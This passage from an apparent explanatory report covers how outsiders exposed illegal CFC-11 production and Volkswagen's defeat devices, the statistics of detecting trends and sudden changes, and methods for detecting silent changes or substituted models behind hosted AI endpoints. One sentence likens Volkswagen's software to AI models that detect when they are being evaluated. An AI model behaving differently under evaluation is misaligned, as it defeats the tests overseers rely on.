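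The researchers also had a clue to where the new CFC-11 was coming from. Every autumn since 2009, the levels of two other industrial gases at Mauna Loa had risen and fallen together as polluted air arrived from eastern Asia. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. The polluted air had been arriving all along, so its CFC-11 content must have changed.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

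Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to map the emissions. Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Bristol, told Eos that the signal becomes more diffuse the farther it travels. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, therefore used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both are close enough to China to record separate plumes as sharp spikes.

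The spikes grew after 2012. The team used weather models to trace the air to its origin, and estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the extra gas came from in or around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts China's share of the global increase at about 40 to 60%.

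Nobody has identified the source of the rest. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded signals consistent with falling emissions in their regions, but many other regions have no station close enough to measure theirs. The two stations could reliably measure emissions only from eastern China, where about 35% of the country's population lives. The missing emissions could have come from elsewhere in China or from an unmonitored country. The unexplained amount may also be smaller than it appears, because the global increase could have been several thousand tonnes below the central estimate.

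The stations' measurements could not show which factory, or even which industry, the emissions came from. Reporters from the New York Times and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, went to look and reported that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants.

China's inspections began in late 2018, after Montzka's team had published but before Rigby's had. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reported that global emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the 2008–2012 average. A second global network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment, recorded the same faster decline in atmospheric CFC-11. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with the other industrial gases.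 Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the drop in emissions, so other places had probably cut theirs too.

The inspectors had found far too little illegal production to explain the emissions. Anyone relying on their reports alone could not have known whether enforcement had worked or how big the problem had been.

The illegal gas will keep escaping for years because most of it probably went into foam. Montzka and colleagues estimated that illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank, the stock of gas still held in foam and other products. The range is wide because air measurements detect only gas that has already leaked. The researchers still expected little additional harm to the ozone layer, provided that production did not resume.

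### Why Volkswagen's cars passed

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a car in the United States. In the main emissions test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule must be the same every time so that cars can be compared fairly, but this also makes the test recognisable, as John German points out in University of Michigan LSA's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen*. German was a senior fellow at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit organisation that provides research to regulators.

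Volkswagen had installed software that detected when a car was being tested, as some AI models have detected when they were being evaluated. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Such software is a *defeat device*, which US law prohibits.

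The regulators repeated the company's tests for about 15% of vehicles and also checked cars already in use, according to ICCT (2015). But they, too, tested in laboratories. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) noted in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that US rules required on-road checks for heavy trucks but not for cars. Better laboratory instruments would not have exposed the breach, because the cars really were clean in the laboratory.

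### Three cars in California

European researchers had already found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal limit, on average, on certain roads. ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that manufacturers could do better, and it expected cars built for the stricter American market to be the evidence. In November 2012 it asked for proposals to test some of them. It hired engineers at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*.

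One of the engineers later wrote that "serendipity played a major role" (Thiruvengadam, 2019). The team had planned to work in West Virginia and Florida, but moved to southern California because it could find cars there. There it could also use the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state regulator. The team's list included a Mercedes-Benz, but the rental agency sold it before the road tests and no other agency in the state had one. The team ended up with a BMW and two Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat.

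Between March and May 2013, the engineers drove the cars with a portable analyser on board that measured the exhaust continuously. Their routes included a Los Angeles highway, a mountain road and busy city streets. One followed, with small changes, the streets that engineers had originally used to design the official test. These are the results for nitrogen oxides, for which the legal limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre:

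| Car | Official test cycle in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | Around or below the limit, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) |

They also drove the Passat to Seattle and back, a trip of about 4,000 km. Its highway emissions averaged six times the limit, though it sometimes met the standard on flat stretches at a steady speed.

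German at first thought the car was malfunctioning, while the engineers blamed their equipment and kept recalibrating it, according to LSA Magazine (2016). But none of the cars showed a fault code, and the two Volkswagens passed the official test. When the team ran its portable analyser beside CARB's laboratory instruments, the analyser measured 0.015 g/km for the Passat and the laboratory instruments measured 0.018 g/km. An instrument that reads slightly low can't explain an excess of five times or more. The road tests should also have been easier than the official test, because the engineers started them with warm engines, while the official test includes a cold start, when exhaust is dirtiest.

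A gap between laboratory and road emissions did not prove cheating, because diesel engines often emit more nitrogen oxides when they work hard. Even the BMW was far over the limit in the mountains, but German could not explain why the Volkswagens exceeded it so heavily in ordinary driving. Thompson and colleagues had detected a discrepancy without attributing it to a cause, a distinction that climate scientists also make. They accused no one, called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, and suggested possible technical causes, such as an undersized catalyst or a decision to use less of the fluid that cleans the exhaust so that owners could refill it less often. They also warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

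### From the road tests to an admission

ICCT sent the results to Volkswagen, CARB and EPA in May 2014. In December Volkswagen announced a recall to update the cars' software and assured the regulators that this would fix the problem. CARB tested some of the recalled cars in May 2015 and found that their emissions were lower but still over the limit.

CARB and EPA then demanded an explanation. They could do so because, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains, every car needs an EPA certificate and a car with a defeat device can't have one. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen's engineers admitted to CARB that they had used such a device. EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September, sixteen months after the university finished its report.

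The regulators also changed how they tested. On 25 September EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices, and CARB told all manufacturers that it would start testing for them immediately. By 2 November the new tests had found evidence of another defeat device, in Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesels, according to a letter from CARB (2015). In all, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

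### Comparing the two cases

| | CFC-11 | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported compliance | Governments, to the UN's Ozone Secretariat | The company, with some repeat tests by regulators |
| What outsiders measured | CFC-11 in the air | Exhaust on the road |
| Start of the breach | Emissions rose from about 2013 | Model year 2009 |
| Outsiders' report | May 2018 | May 2014 |
| What it left unknown | Who was making the gas, and where | Why the cars emitted so much |
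| What ended the breach | Inspections and enforcement in China and elsewhere | Regulators' retests and demand for an explanation |

The official evidence failed for different reasons in the two cases. Reports of CFC-11 production were incomplete because factories operating illegally are unlikely to declare their output. The Volkswagen tests measured exhaust accurately, but the cars behaved differently during the test. In both cases, officials relied on a substitute for what they cared about, using declared production to track CFC-11 in the air and laboratory exhaust to track pollution on the streets. The outside teams measured something much closer to the actual harm, which the people breaking the rules had not found a way to disguise.

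Outsiders took about five years to report each breach, again for different reasons. The CFC-11 team needed several years of readings to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary shift in the winds. Montzka was already presenting the uneven decline at conferences in 2016, when it was still unclear whether circulation explained it. The Volkswagen team needed only one spring, because it could compare its readings with a legal limit and with laboratory results from the same cars. Somebody could probably have found that breach years earlier, but nobody with the right equipment had tested those cars on the road.

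NOAA was continuing a long record and ICCT hoped to find clean cars, so neither team set out to find a violation. ICCT's study was much closer to the targeted monitoring that Nichols and Williams recommend, because it was testing a prediction. Like Mauna Loa, both are successes that people remember, but CFC-11 production far from any station, or a violation in a car model that nobody tested on the road, might never have been found.

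The outsiders also had no power to stop what they had found. Montzka's team couldn't inspect a factory, and the West Virginia engineers couldn't make Volkswagen answer questions. But they and the regulators could measure again after the authorities or the company had acted. In 2019, measurements of the air over the Pacific confirmed that CFC-11 emissions had fallen, while CARB's retests in 2015 showed that Volkswagen's promised repair had not worked.

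## How long must a record run before a real change stands out from noise?

How long a monitor must run to detect a change depends mainly on how large the change is compared with the noise. It took several years for CFC-11 and one spring for Volkswagen's cars. Statisticians can estimate the wait in advance, using one calculation for a steady trend, such as the rise of carbon dioxide, and another for a sudden step, such as a provider replacing the model behind an endpoint.

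### The standard estimate for a trend

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for monthly readings:

years needed = [(3.3 × *s*/*b*) × √((1 + *φ*)/(1 − *φ*))]^(2/3)

Here *b* is the trend per year, and *s* is the noise, measured as the standard deviation of the monthly values after removing the trend and seasonal cycle, in the same units as *b*. *φ* (phi) measures how strongly one month's noise resembles the next. When *φ* is 0, an unusually high month doesn't help predict the next one. If it is 0.7, the next month will on average be 70% as far above normal. Twelve such months contain about as much information as two independent ones, so a record with persistent noise has to run longer.

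Weatherhead and colleagues count a trend as detected, with 95% confidence, when the estimate is at least two standard errors from zero. Estimates vary by chance, so a real trend of exactly two standard errors would pass this test only half the time. A trend must be about 3.3 standard errors from zero to have a 90% chance of passing.

The power of 2/3 appears because a longer record contains more readings and also gives the trend more time to add up. Doubling the length of a record therefore cuts the uncertainty in the trend by a factor of 2.8, compared with a factor of 1.4 from the extra readings alone.

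These three cases use round numbers chosen for illustration:

| Illustrative case | Trend per year | Noise | *φ* | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early carbon dioxide | 0.8 ppm | 0.3 ppm | 0.7 | (1.24 × 2.38)^(2/3) ≈ 2 |
| Slow ozone loss | 0.1% | 3% | 0.3 | (99 × 1.36)^(2/3) ≈ 26 |
| Fast ozone loss | 3% | 3% | 0.3 | (3.3 × 1.36)^(2/3) ≈ 2.7 |

The first result fits Keeling's experience at the South Pole. The second case is close to the global loss that scientists predicted before 1985, which is why nobody expected to detect it soon.

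The third case has roughly the rate of loss at Halley, but it underestimates the wait there because Halley's ozone collapsed only in spring. Comparing Octobers gives one useful reading a year instead of twelve, which raises the wait to about five years with the same noise. October readings were also unusually noisy, and if their noise were 10%, the wait would be about 11 years.

### Choosing where to measure

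The formula can also help people decide where to put an instrument. Weatherhead and colleagues compared 14 American stations that measured ultraviolet light. A trend of 5% a decade would take 16 years to detect in El Paso and 20 in Detroit, where there was more noise. But past ozone losses implied a larger trend in Detroit. Using the trend expected for each city, detection would take 26 years in Detroit and 33 in El Paso. A place with little noise is therefore a poor choice if little is likely to change there, as a season with little noise was for Antarctic ozone.

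All of these estimates depend on knowing *φ*, which takes years of data to measure well. For ozone over Tateno, in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years to detect a trend of 0.3% a year. If researchers had estimated *φ* from only two years of readings, the true answer could plausibly lie anywhere from 9 to 20 years. Ignoring *φ* is worse. With noise of 10% and a trend of 5% a decade, someone who assumed the months were independent would plan for 16 years but would need 23 if *φ* were 0.5.

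### Gaps, new instruments and moved stations

A gap in a record adds little uncertainty to a trend estimate if the same well-calibrated instrument resumes measuring afterwards. The estimated slope depends mostly on data near the ends of the record, so losing one year from the middle of a 20-year record barely changes the uncertainty, while losing the last year increases it by about 8%.

A change of instrument or site does serious harm when the readings before and after it differ by an unknown amount. Analysts then have to estimate both the size of the jump and the trend from the same data. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a jump halfway through the record doubles the uncertainty in the trend and makes the necessary record about 1.59 times as long, so the slow ozone loss would take about 42 years to detect instead of 26. A jump a quarter of the way through lengthens the necessary record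 by about a third.

Ignoring the jump can produce a false trend. If the noise has no persistence, a jump of size *d* halfway through an *n*-year record produces a false trend of 1.5 × *d*/*n* per year. A new instrument that reads 2% low, introduced halfway through a 20-year record, would add a false decline of 0.15% a year, which is more than the real decline in the slow ozone case.

Ultraviolet readings in Albuquerque seemed to fall by 0.85% a year between 1978 and 1990. When the researchers allowed for a drop of about 9% in September 1986, the trend became a rise of 0.10% a year, with a standard error of 0.32, which is indistinguishable from no trend. Nobody knew what had caused the drop. If the ultraviolet light itself had changed, treating the drop as an instrument fault would have removed a real event from the record.

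Running the old and new instruments side by side for a time, as at Mauna Loa, largely solves this problem because it shows the size of the jump. In one ten-year example, a jump of unknown size made the trend 1.8 times as uncertain as in an unbroken record. Good comparison data reduced that to 1.2 times.

How long two instruments must overlap depends on the fault people want to rule out. For two satellite instruments that measured the Sun's ultraviolet light, *How long do satellites need to overlap?* (Weatherhead, Harder and colleagues, 2017) calculated that about five months would be enough to measure a constant difference between them to within 1%. Measuring any drift between them to within 0.1% a year would take two and a half years. One unexpected jump during the overlap could lengthen these times by as much as 50%.

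Without an overlap, researchers have to bridge the gap with less accurate data. Two successive satellite instruments called ACRIM measured the Sun's total output, with a gap of about two years between their records. According to the US National Academies, researchers linked the two records through less precise instruments on other satellites, whose absolute values differed by 0.5%. The trend they were looking for was about 0.03% a decade. In *Predicting trend errors in the presence of data gaps*, Richardson, Lebsock and colleagues (2026) report more than 20 years of scientific disagreement over that gap. They also show by simulation that a trend usually becomes more certain as a record grows, but not if the error in bridging a gap is too large.

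The satellite record of how much energy the Earth receives and gives off now faces the same danger. In *Continuity in Top-of-Atmosphere Earth Radiation Budget Observations*, Loeb, Doelling and colleagues (2024) estimated the chance of a gap at 33% in 2028 and 60% in 2035. They found that bridging a gap with other data would produce errors four times as large as an overlap would. In 2003, the parties to the UN climate convention adopted in full the monitoring principles of the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), which require a suitable overlap between old and new systems. People who replace an outgrown AI test with a harder one face the same problem.

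### How many runs reveal a sudden step

A hosted model usually changes in steps, when its provider alters something, so the formula for trends does not apply. Instead, a monitor compares results from before and after a date. Suppose an AI system used to complete 70% of a set of programming tasks and now completes 67%. Each run passes or fails partly by chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts the standard sample-size formula to AI tests. For independent runs with pass rates *p*₁ before and *p*₂ after, it becomes

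runs on each side = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real drop of this size four times out of five. With the example's numbers,

7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2211)/0.03² ≈ 3,760

The monitor therefore needs about 3,760 runs before the change and 3,760 after it. At 100 runs a week, that is almost nine months on each side. Comparing one week with another would reliably detect only a drop of about 19 percentage points or more. Smaller drops require more runs, from about 960 on each side for a drop of six points to about 33,000 for one point.

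### Using the same tasks twice

Much of the noise comes from the choice of tasks, because a batch that happens to be easy raises the pass rate. A monitor can remove most of this noise by giving the system the same tasks before and after, and comparing the results task by task. If *r* is the correlation between the two results on a task, the 3,760 runs fall to roughly 3,760 × (1 − *r*), which is 1,880 for a correlation of 0.5 and 940 for 0.75.

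A correlation of about 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that pairing typically cuts the variance of the difference by about half. Two versions of the same system may be more strongly correlated, which would reduce the variance further.

The rest of the noise comes from the fact that a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and averaging several attempts reduces it. Wang gives figures for a test of 164 programming questions and models that answer about half of them correctly. If the two scores come from separate sets of questions, they must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing, which uses the same questions for both scores, lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated attempts as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

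Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by turning down the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. This changes the behaviour under study, and it can make scores noisier by turning near-even guesses into answers that are always right or always wrong.

The number of different tasks a monitor needs depends on what it is meant to show. Showing that a system has become worse at programming in general takes many tasks, since a few might not be typical. A small fixed set, run repeatedly, is enough to show that something behind the endpoint has changed. Keeping the set fixed stops the choice of tasks from adding noise, but the monitor will miss any change that does not affect those tasks.

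Counting related tasks as independent also makes a result look more precise than it is. A model's answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, just as one warm month tends to follow another. In a reading test of 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple estimate, so the test was only about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Such underestimates seem to be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical published standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

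### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

All the calculations so far assume that somebody collects the data and tests it once, but a monitor has to keep testing. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. The chance that 52 independent weekly tests all raise no alarm is 0.95⁵², or about 7%, so a monitor who tests every week for a year has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

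Testing each week at a stricter threshold of 0.05/52, or about 0.1%, keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year below 5%. But it more than doubles the number of runs needed each week to detect the same change, and the 5% limit covers only that year. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any ordinary test repeated for ever will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model.

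Real checks are rarely independent, because successive tests often share data. This overlap usually lowers the false-alarm rate, but not to the intended level. In a simulation of competing forecasts, *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) found that tests nominally at the 5% level gave false results up to 15% of the time if people could choose when to stop. Comparing every week with the same baseline can also mislead, because if the baseline week happened to be a lucky one, every later week will look like a decline.

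*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used AI test data to simulate a monitor that repeated an ordinary 5% test on the most recent results whenever a new one arrived. The monitor raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanging streams from one data set and 67% from another. A test designed for continuous use raised false alarms in about 3%.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Such tests often use an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that the name is only a few years old, though statisticians have used the idea in other forms for most of a century. To see how it works, suppose a monitor starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the system has become worse, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. Fair bets make no profit on average, so if the monitor wins a lot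 of money, that is evidence that the system has become worse.

To test for a fall from 70% to 67%, the monitor multiplies its money after each run by the probability of that result at the lower pass rate, divided by its probability at the normal one:

- after a pass, by 0.67/0.70, or about 0.957
- after a fail, by 0.33/0.30, or 1.10

If the true rate is still 70%, the average multiplier is 0.70 × 0.957 + 0.30 × 1.10 = 1, so the bet is fair. Suppose the first five runs are fail, fail, pass, fail, pass. The $1 becomes $1.10, $1.21, $1.16, $1.27 and then $1.22, which is very weak evidence of a change. If 40 of the first 100 runs fail, when 30 would be normal, the monitor has $3.27. A second hundred like the first brings it to $10.70, and a third to about $35.

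If nothing has changed, the chance that the money *ever* reaches *c* dollars is at most 1/*c*, a result known as Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains. A monitor that raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising a false one, whether it looks once a year or after every run, and however long it continues. A monitor that tracks ten measures can keep the same overall guarantee by waiting until the money on any one of them reaches $200.

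This flexibility has a price. If the amount of data is fixed in advance, an ordinary test done once at the end is more likely to detect a small change. An e-value test has the advantage when the size of the change is unknown. In the example, a real fall to 67% would take about 1,400 runs on average to raise the alarm, but a fall to 50% would take only about 120, and the monitor could stop there. (The figure of 1,400 is not comparable with the earlier 3,760, because this monitor already knows the normal pass rate and looks only for a decline.)

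The guarantee also depends on having the right baseline. If the normal pass rate was 68% but the monitor had recorded 70% after a lucky start, its money would tend to grow even though nothing had changed, and it would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. The time needed for the test therefore includes the time spent measuring the baseline.

A change that comes late is harder to catch, because the monitor loses money while the system is stable. After 1,000 normal runs it would typically have about 13 cents left, and would have to win back its losses before reaching $20. Topping the money up to $1 whenever it falls below that makes the monitor react faster but gives up the lifetime guarantee, so its designers have to decide how often they can accept a false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the monitoring of AI systems as a trade-off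 between false alarms and delay.

Small changes are still slow to detect with any of these methods. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) used e-values to monitor a model that they deliberately changed. Their system detected a new model version at the next check but took 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in the randomness of the answers.

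## How can an outsider tell that a hosted AI model has changed?

An outsider usually sees only a hosted model's name and its answers. To find out whether the system has changed, the outsider can look for a shift in the answers or ask the provider for evidence of what it is running. So far, providers have offered little evidence that outsiders can check. Testing the answers has become much easier, and since late 2025 researchers have found ways to check many endpoints every hour for less than a dollar a year per endpoint.

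### When a finding still applies

Suppose a research group reports that a hosted model refuses 90% of one kind of dangerous request, and a second group later measures 70%. The first group may have made a mistake, the second may have measured differently, or the model may have changed. Unless someone can rule out a change, the second result doesn't show that the first was wrong.

Ristea and Mavroudis define the condition for reusing a finding. A configuration *s* is everything behind the name that might affect the behaviour in question. Let *r*(*i*, *c*) be the configuration that answers when someone uses the name *i* in circumstances *c*, such as a particular date, country or account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances *C* if

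*r*(*i*, *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*

A finding about *s* then applies to anyone who uses the name within *C*. If the name is not stable, the finding may still be true of the system the first group tested, but nobody else can tell whether they have reached that system. A name can be stable for a week but not a year, or in one country but not another. A regulator who certifies a model for a year therefore needs a name that stays stable for that long.

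### The provider's own label

OpenAI has offered an unusually detailed label, a short code called the *system fingerprint* that it returns with each answer. It advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the underlying system had changed. To test the label, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 codes from six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt from the same account each time, with randomness set to zero, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

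| Model name (11,600 requests each) | Different codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 19% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 15% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7% |

Each of the six names returned more than one code, even the dated ones that are supposed to stay fixed. OpenAI didn't necessarily change a model 223 times. It has never explained exactly what the code covers, and many codes may mark machines or software versions that give nearly identical answers. But the code changes too often for researchers to use it to judge whether an old finding still applies. OpenAI now lists the code as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

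*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine providers and found that all offered dated or versioned model names, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluation. Only Anthropic's evaluation named the exact version tested, and some of its figures came from other internal versions. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in 19 months. It announced them in its release notes, but a program using that name would have received no warning.

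### Comparing whole answers

Without a reliable label, an outsider has to judge from the model's answers. One method is *model equality testing*, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed. The tester collects many answers to the same prompts from two endpoints, or from one endpoint at two times. If answers differ more between the two sets than within each set, the sets probably came from different systems.

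Three researchers tested companies that host Meta's Llama models by comparing the hosted models' answers with those of a reference copy, which anyone can run because Llama's weights can be downloaded. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that 11 of 31 endpoints gave answers that were statistically incompatible with the original model.

Frequently comparing whole answers is also expensive. The DailyBench project ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, but it ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

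### Reading the probabilities behind one token

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Before each choice, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the highest of these probabilities, usually 5 to 20, as natural logarithms called *log probabilities*. A probability of 60% becomes −0.51, and 1% becomes −4.6.

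Log probabilities reveal much more than the chosen token does. Suppose an update lowers a token's probability from 60% to 58%. Detecting that drop reliably from the text alone would take about 9,500 answers before the update and 9,500 after it, according to the formula used earlier for pass rates. The log probability would move from −0.51 to −0.54, and a few readings would be enough to detect the change if it were otherwise steady.

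In practice log probabilities fluctuate a little. Providers process many users' requests together, and the number in each batch slightly alters the arithmetic. Requests may also go to different hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore compare averages:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. Repeat this several times.
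2. Do the same in a later period.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Find the gap between the two averages for each token, ignoring its sign, and average the gaps. Call the result *S*.
5. Pool the readings from both periods, split them at random into two equal groups and calculate *S* again. Repeat this many times. If random splits rarely produce an *S* as large as the real one, the system has probably changed.

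Here is an invented example with two tokens and four readings in each period:

| | Token A | Average | Token B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.50, −0.52, −0.51, −0.51 | −0.51 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 |
| After | −0.60, −0.58, −0.62, −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.05, −1.07, −1.03, −1.05 | −1.05 |

The gaps are 0.09 and 0.15, so *S* is 0.12. If the first two readings from each period form one group and the rest form another, the gaps shrink to 0.01 and 0, and *S* falls to 0.005. There are 70 ways to split eight readings into two groups of four, and only two of them, the real split and the same split with the groups swapped, give an *S* of 0.12 or more. If nothing had really changed, the chance of an *S* this large would be 2/70, or about 3%. With three readings in each period, the chance could never be lower than 2/20, or 10%, however large the change.

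### How well tracking works

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 changed copies of five small models whose weights are public. They made each change by giving a model a little extra training, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. They measured each detection method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed copy a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would have an AUC of 1.

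| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Tracking is clearly far cheaper, but it is less certain that it is more accurate than the algebra questions, because the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.864–0.958 and 0.802–0.944). Model equality testing may have done badly because many of the changes were tiny and each test used only ten answers per prompt. Tracking could often detect a single step of extra training.

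The team also checked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so there may have been 35 separate events.

Nobody had a list of real changes to check these results against, so the team set a very high threshold for an alarm. *S* had to exceed 1.0, which means that token probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. It also had to be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The change in the worked example would not have triggered an alarm. The field study must therefore have missed many of the small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory, and its false alarm rate is unknown.

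No provider confirmed a particular change. The team had asked some of them about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Of the 37 alarms, 34 involved models with public weights. Anyone can download these models, but a hosting company's customers can't see which version the company runs or how it is configured. The team found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, one of the models whose system fingerprint kept changing in the later test by Ristea and Mavroudis. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many of the fingerprint changes reflected differences too small to affect the answers much.

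### Questions with two nearly tied answers

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 164 did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that uses only the output text. It relies on *border inputs*, for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice.

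These inputs are useful because of *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. If two tokens have internal scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, then at temperature *T* the first is more likely than the second by a factor of

*e*^((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*)

When the scores are tied, this factor is 1, so each token appears half the time. If an update moves the scores apart by 0.01, the factor becomes 1.01 at a temperature of 1, which is too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes about 22,000, and the model picks the same token almost every time. On ordinary inputs, where one token is far ahead, a low temperature instead hides small changes, because the model picks that token both before and after the update.

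Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and the fluctuations from batching make near-ties common. To find them, the team sends random short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five of these border inputs as a baseline. Each later check needs only 15 requests, three per input. If every input still had evenly tied answers, the chance that each of the five would give three identical answers would be about one in a thousand.

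On the altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best rival that used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

The team searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on up to 78% of them. This figure may not apply to the most expensive models, because the team left out endpoints whose average price was above $0.50 per million tokens. In a separate trial, the team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one on 29 January 2026. Another notice may explain two more, but the other five remain unconfirmed.

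### Fingerprints from ordinary questions

A border input for one model is usually no use for another, so the monitor may have to find new ones after each change. The system that Leshin and colleagues tested with e-values avoids this by putting the same fixed panel of prompts to every endpoint. Each check uses 800 short requests. Software converts every answer into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar answers are close together. For each prompt it then calculates the *energy distance*:

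2 × (average distance between old and new answers) − (average distance among old answers) − (average distance among new answers)

If nothing has changed, new answers are about as far from old ones as the old ones are from each other, so the result is close to zero. The system adds up the results for all the prompts, then uses random shuffling, as in log probability tracking, to test whether the total is unusually large.

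In November 2025 the team compared companies that hosted Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's version raised an alarm. A monitor has no settled baseline for an endpoint that variable, so counting alarms is little help in working out when the provider changed something.

Bruckner's method uses even simpler questions, such as asking for a random number, colour or city in one word. AI models are bad at choosing randomly, and the answers they overuse differ from model to model. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47. The study covered 165 models in four languages and cost under $35. Using all the questions, the method had a 7.3% error rate in checking whether an endpoint was serving the advertised model, at the setting where false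 alarms and misses are equally common.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test for catching resellers who secretly substitute a cheaper model. The tester asks five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compares the answer tallies with a stored record from an endpoint known to be genuine. The researchers tried the test on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four they studied most closely, it was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per check.

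The test was much less reliable at distinguishing a new model from new instructions. When the researchers kept DeepSeek Flash but told it to answer in lower case, the test raised an alarm at least 99% of the time. Someone looking only for a substituted model would count these as false alarms, although they correctly show that something in the system has changed.

### What an alarm leaves open

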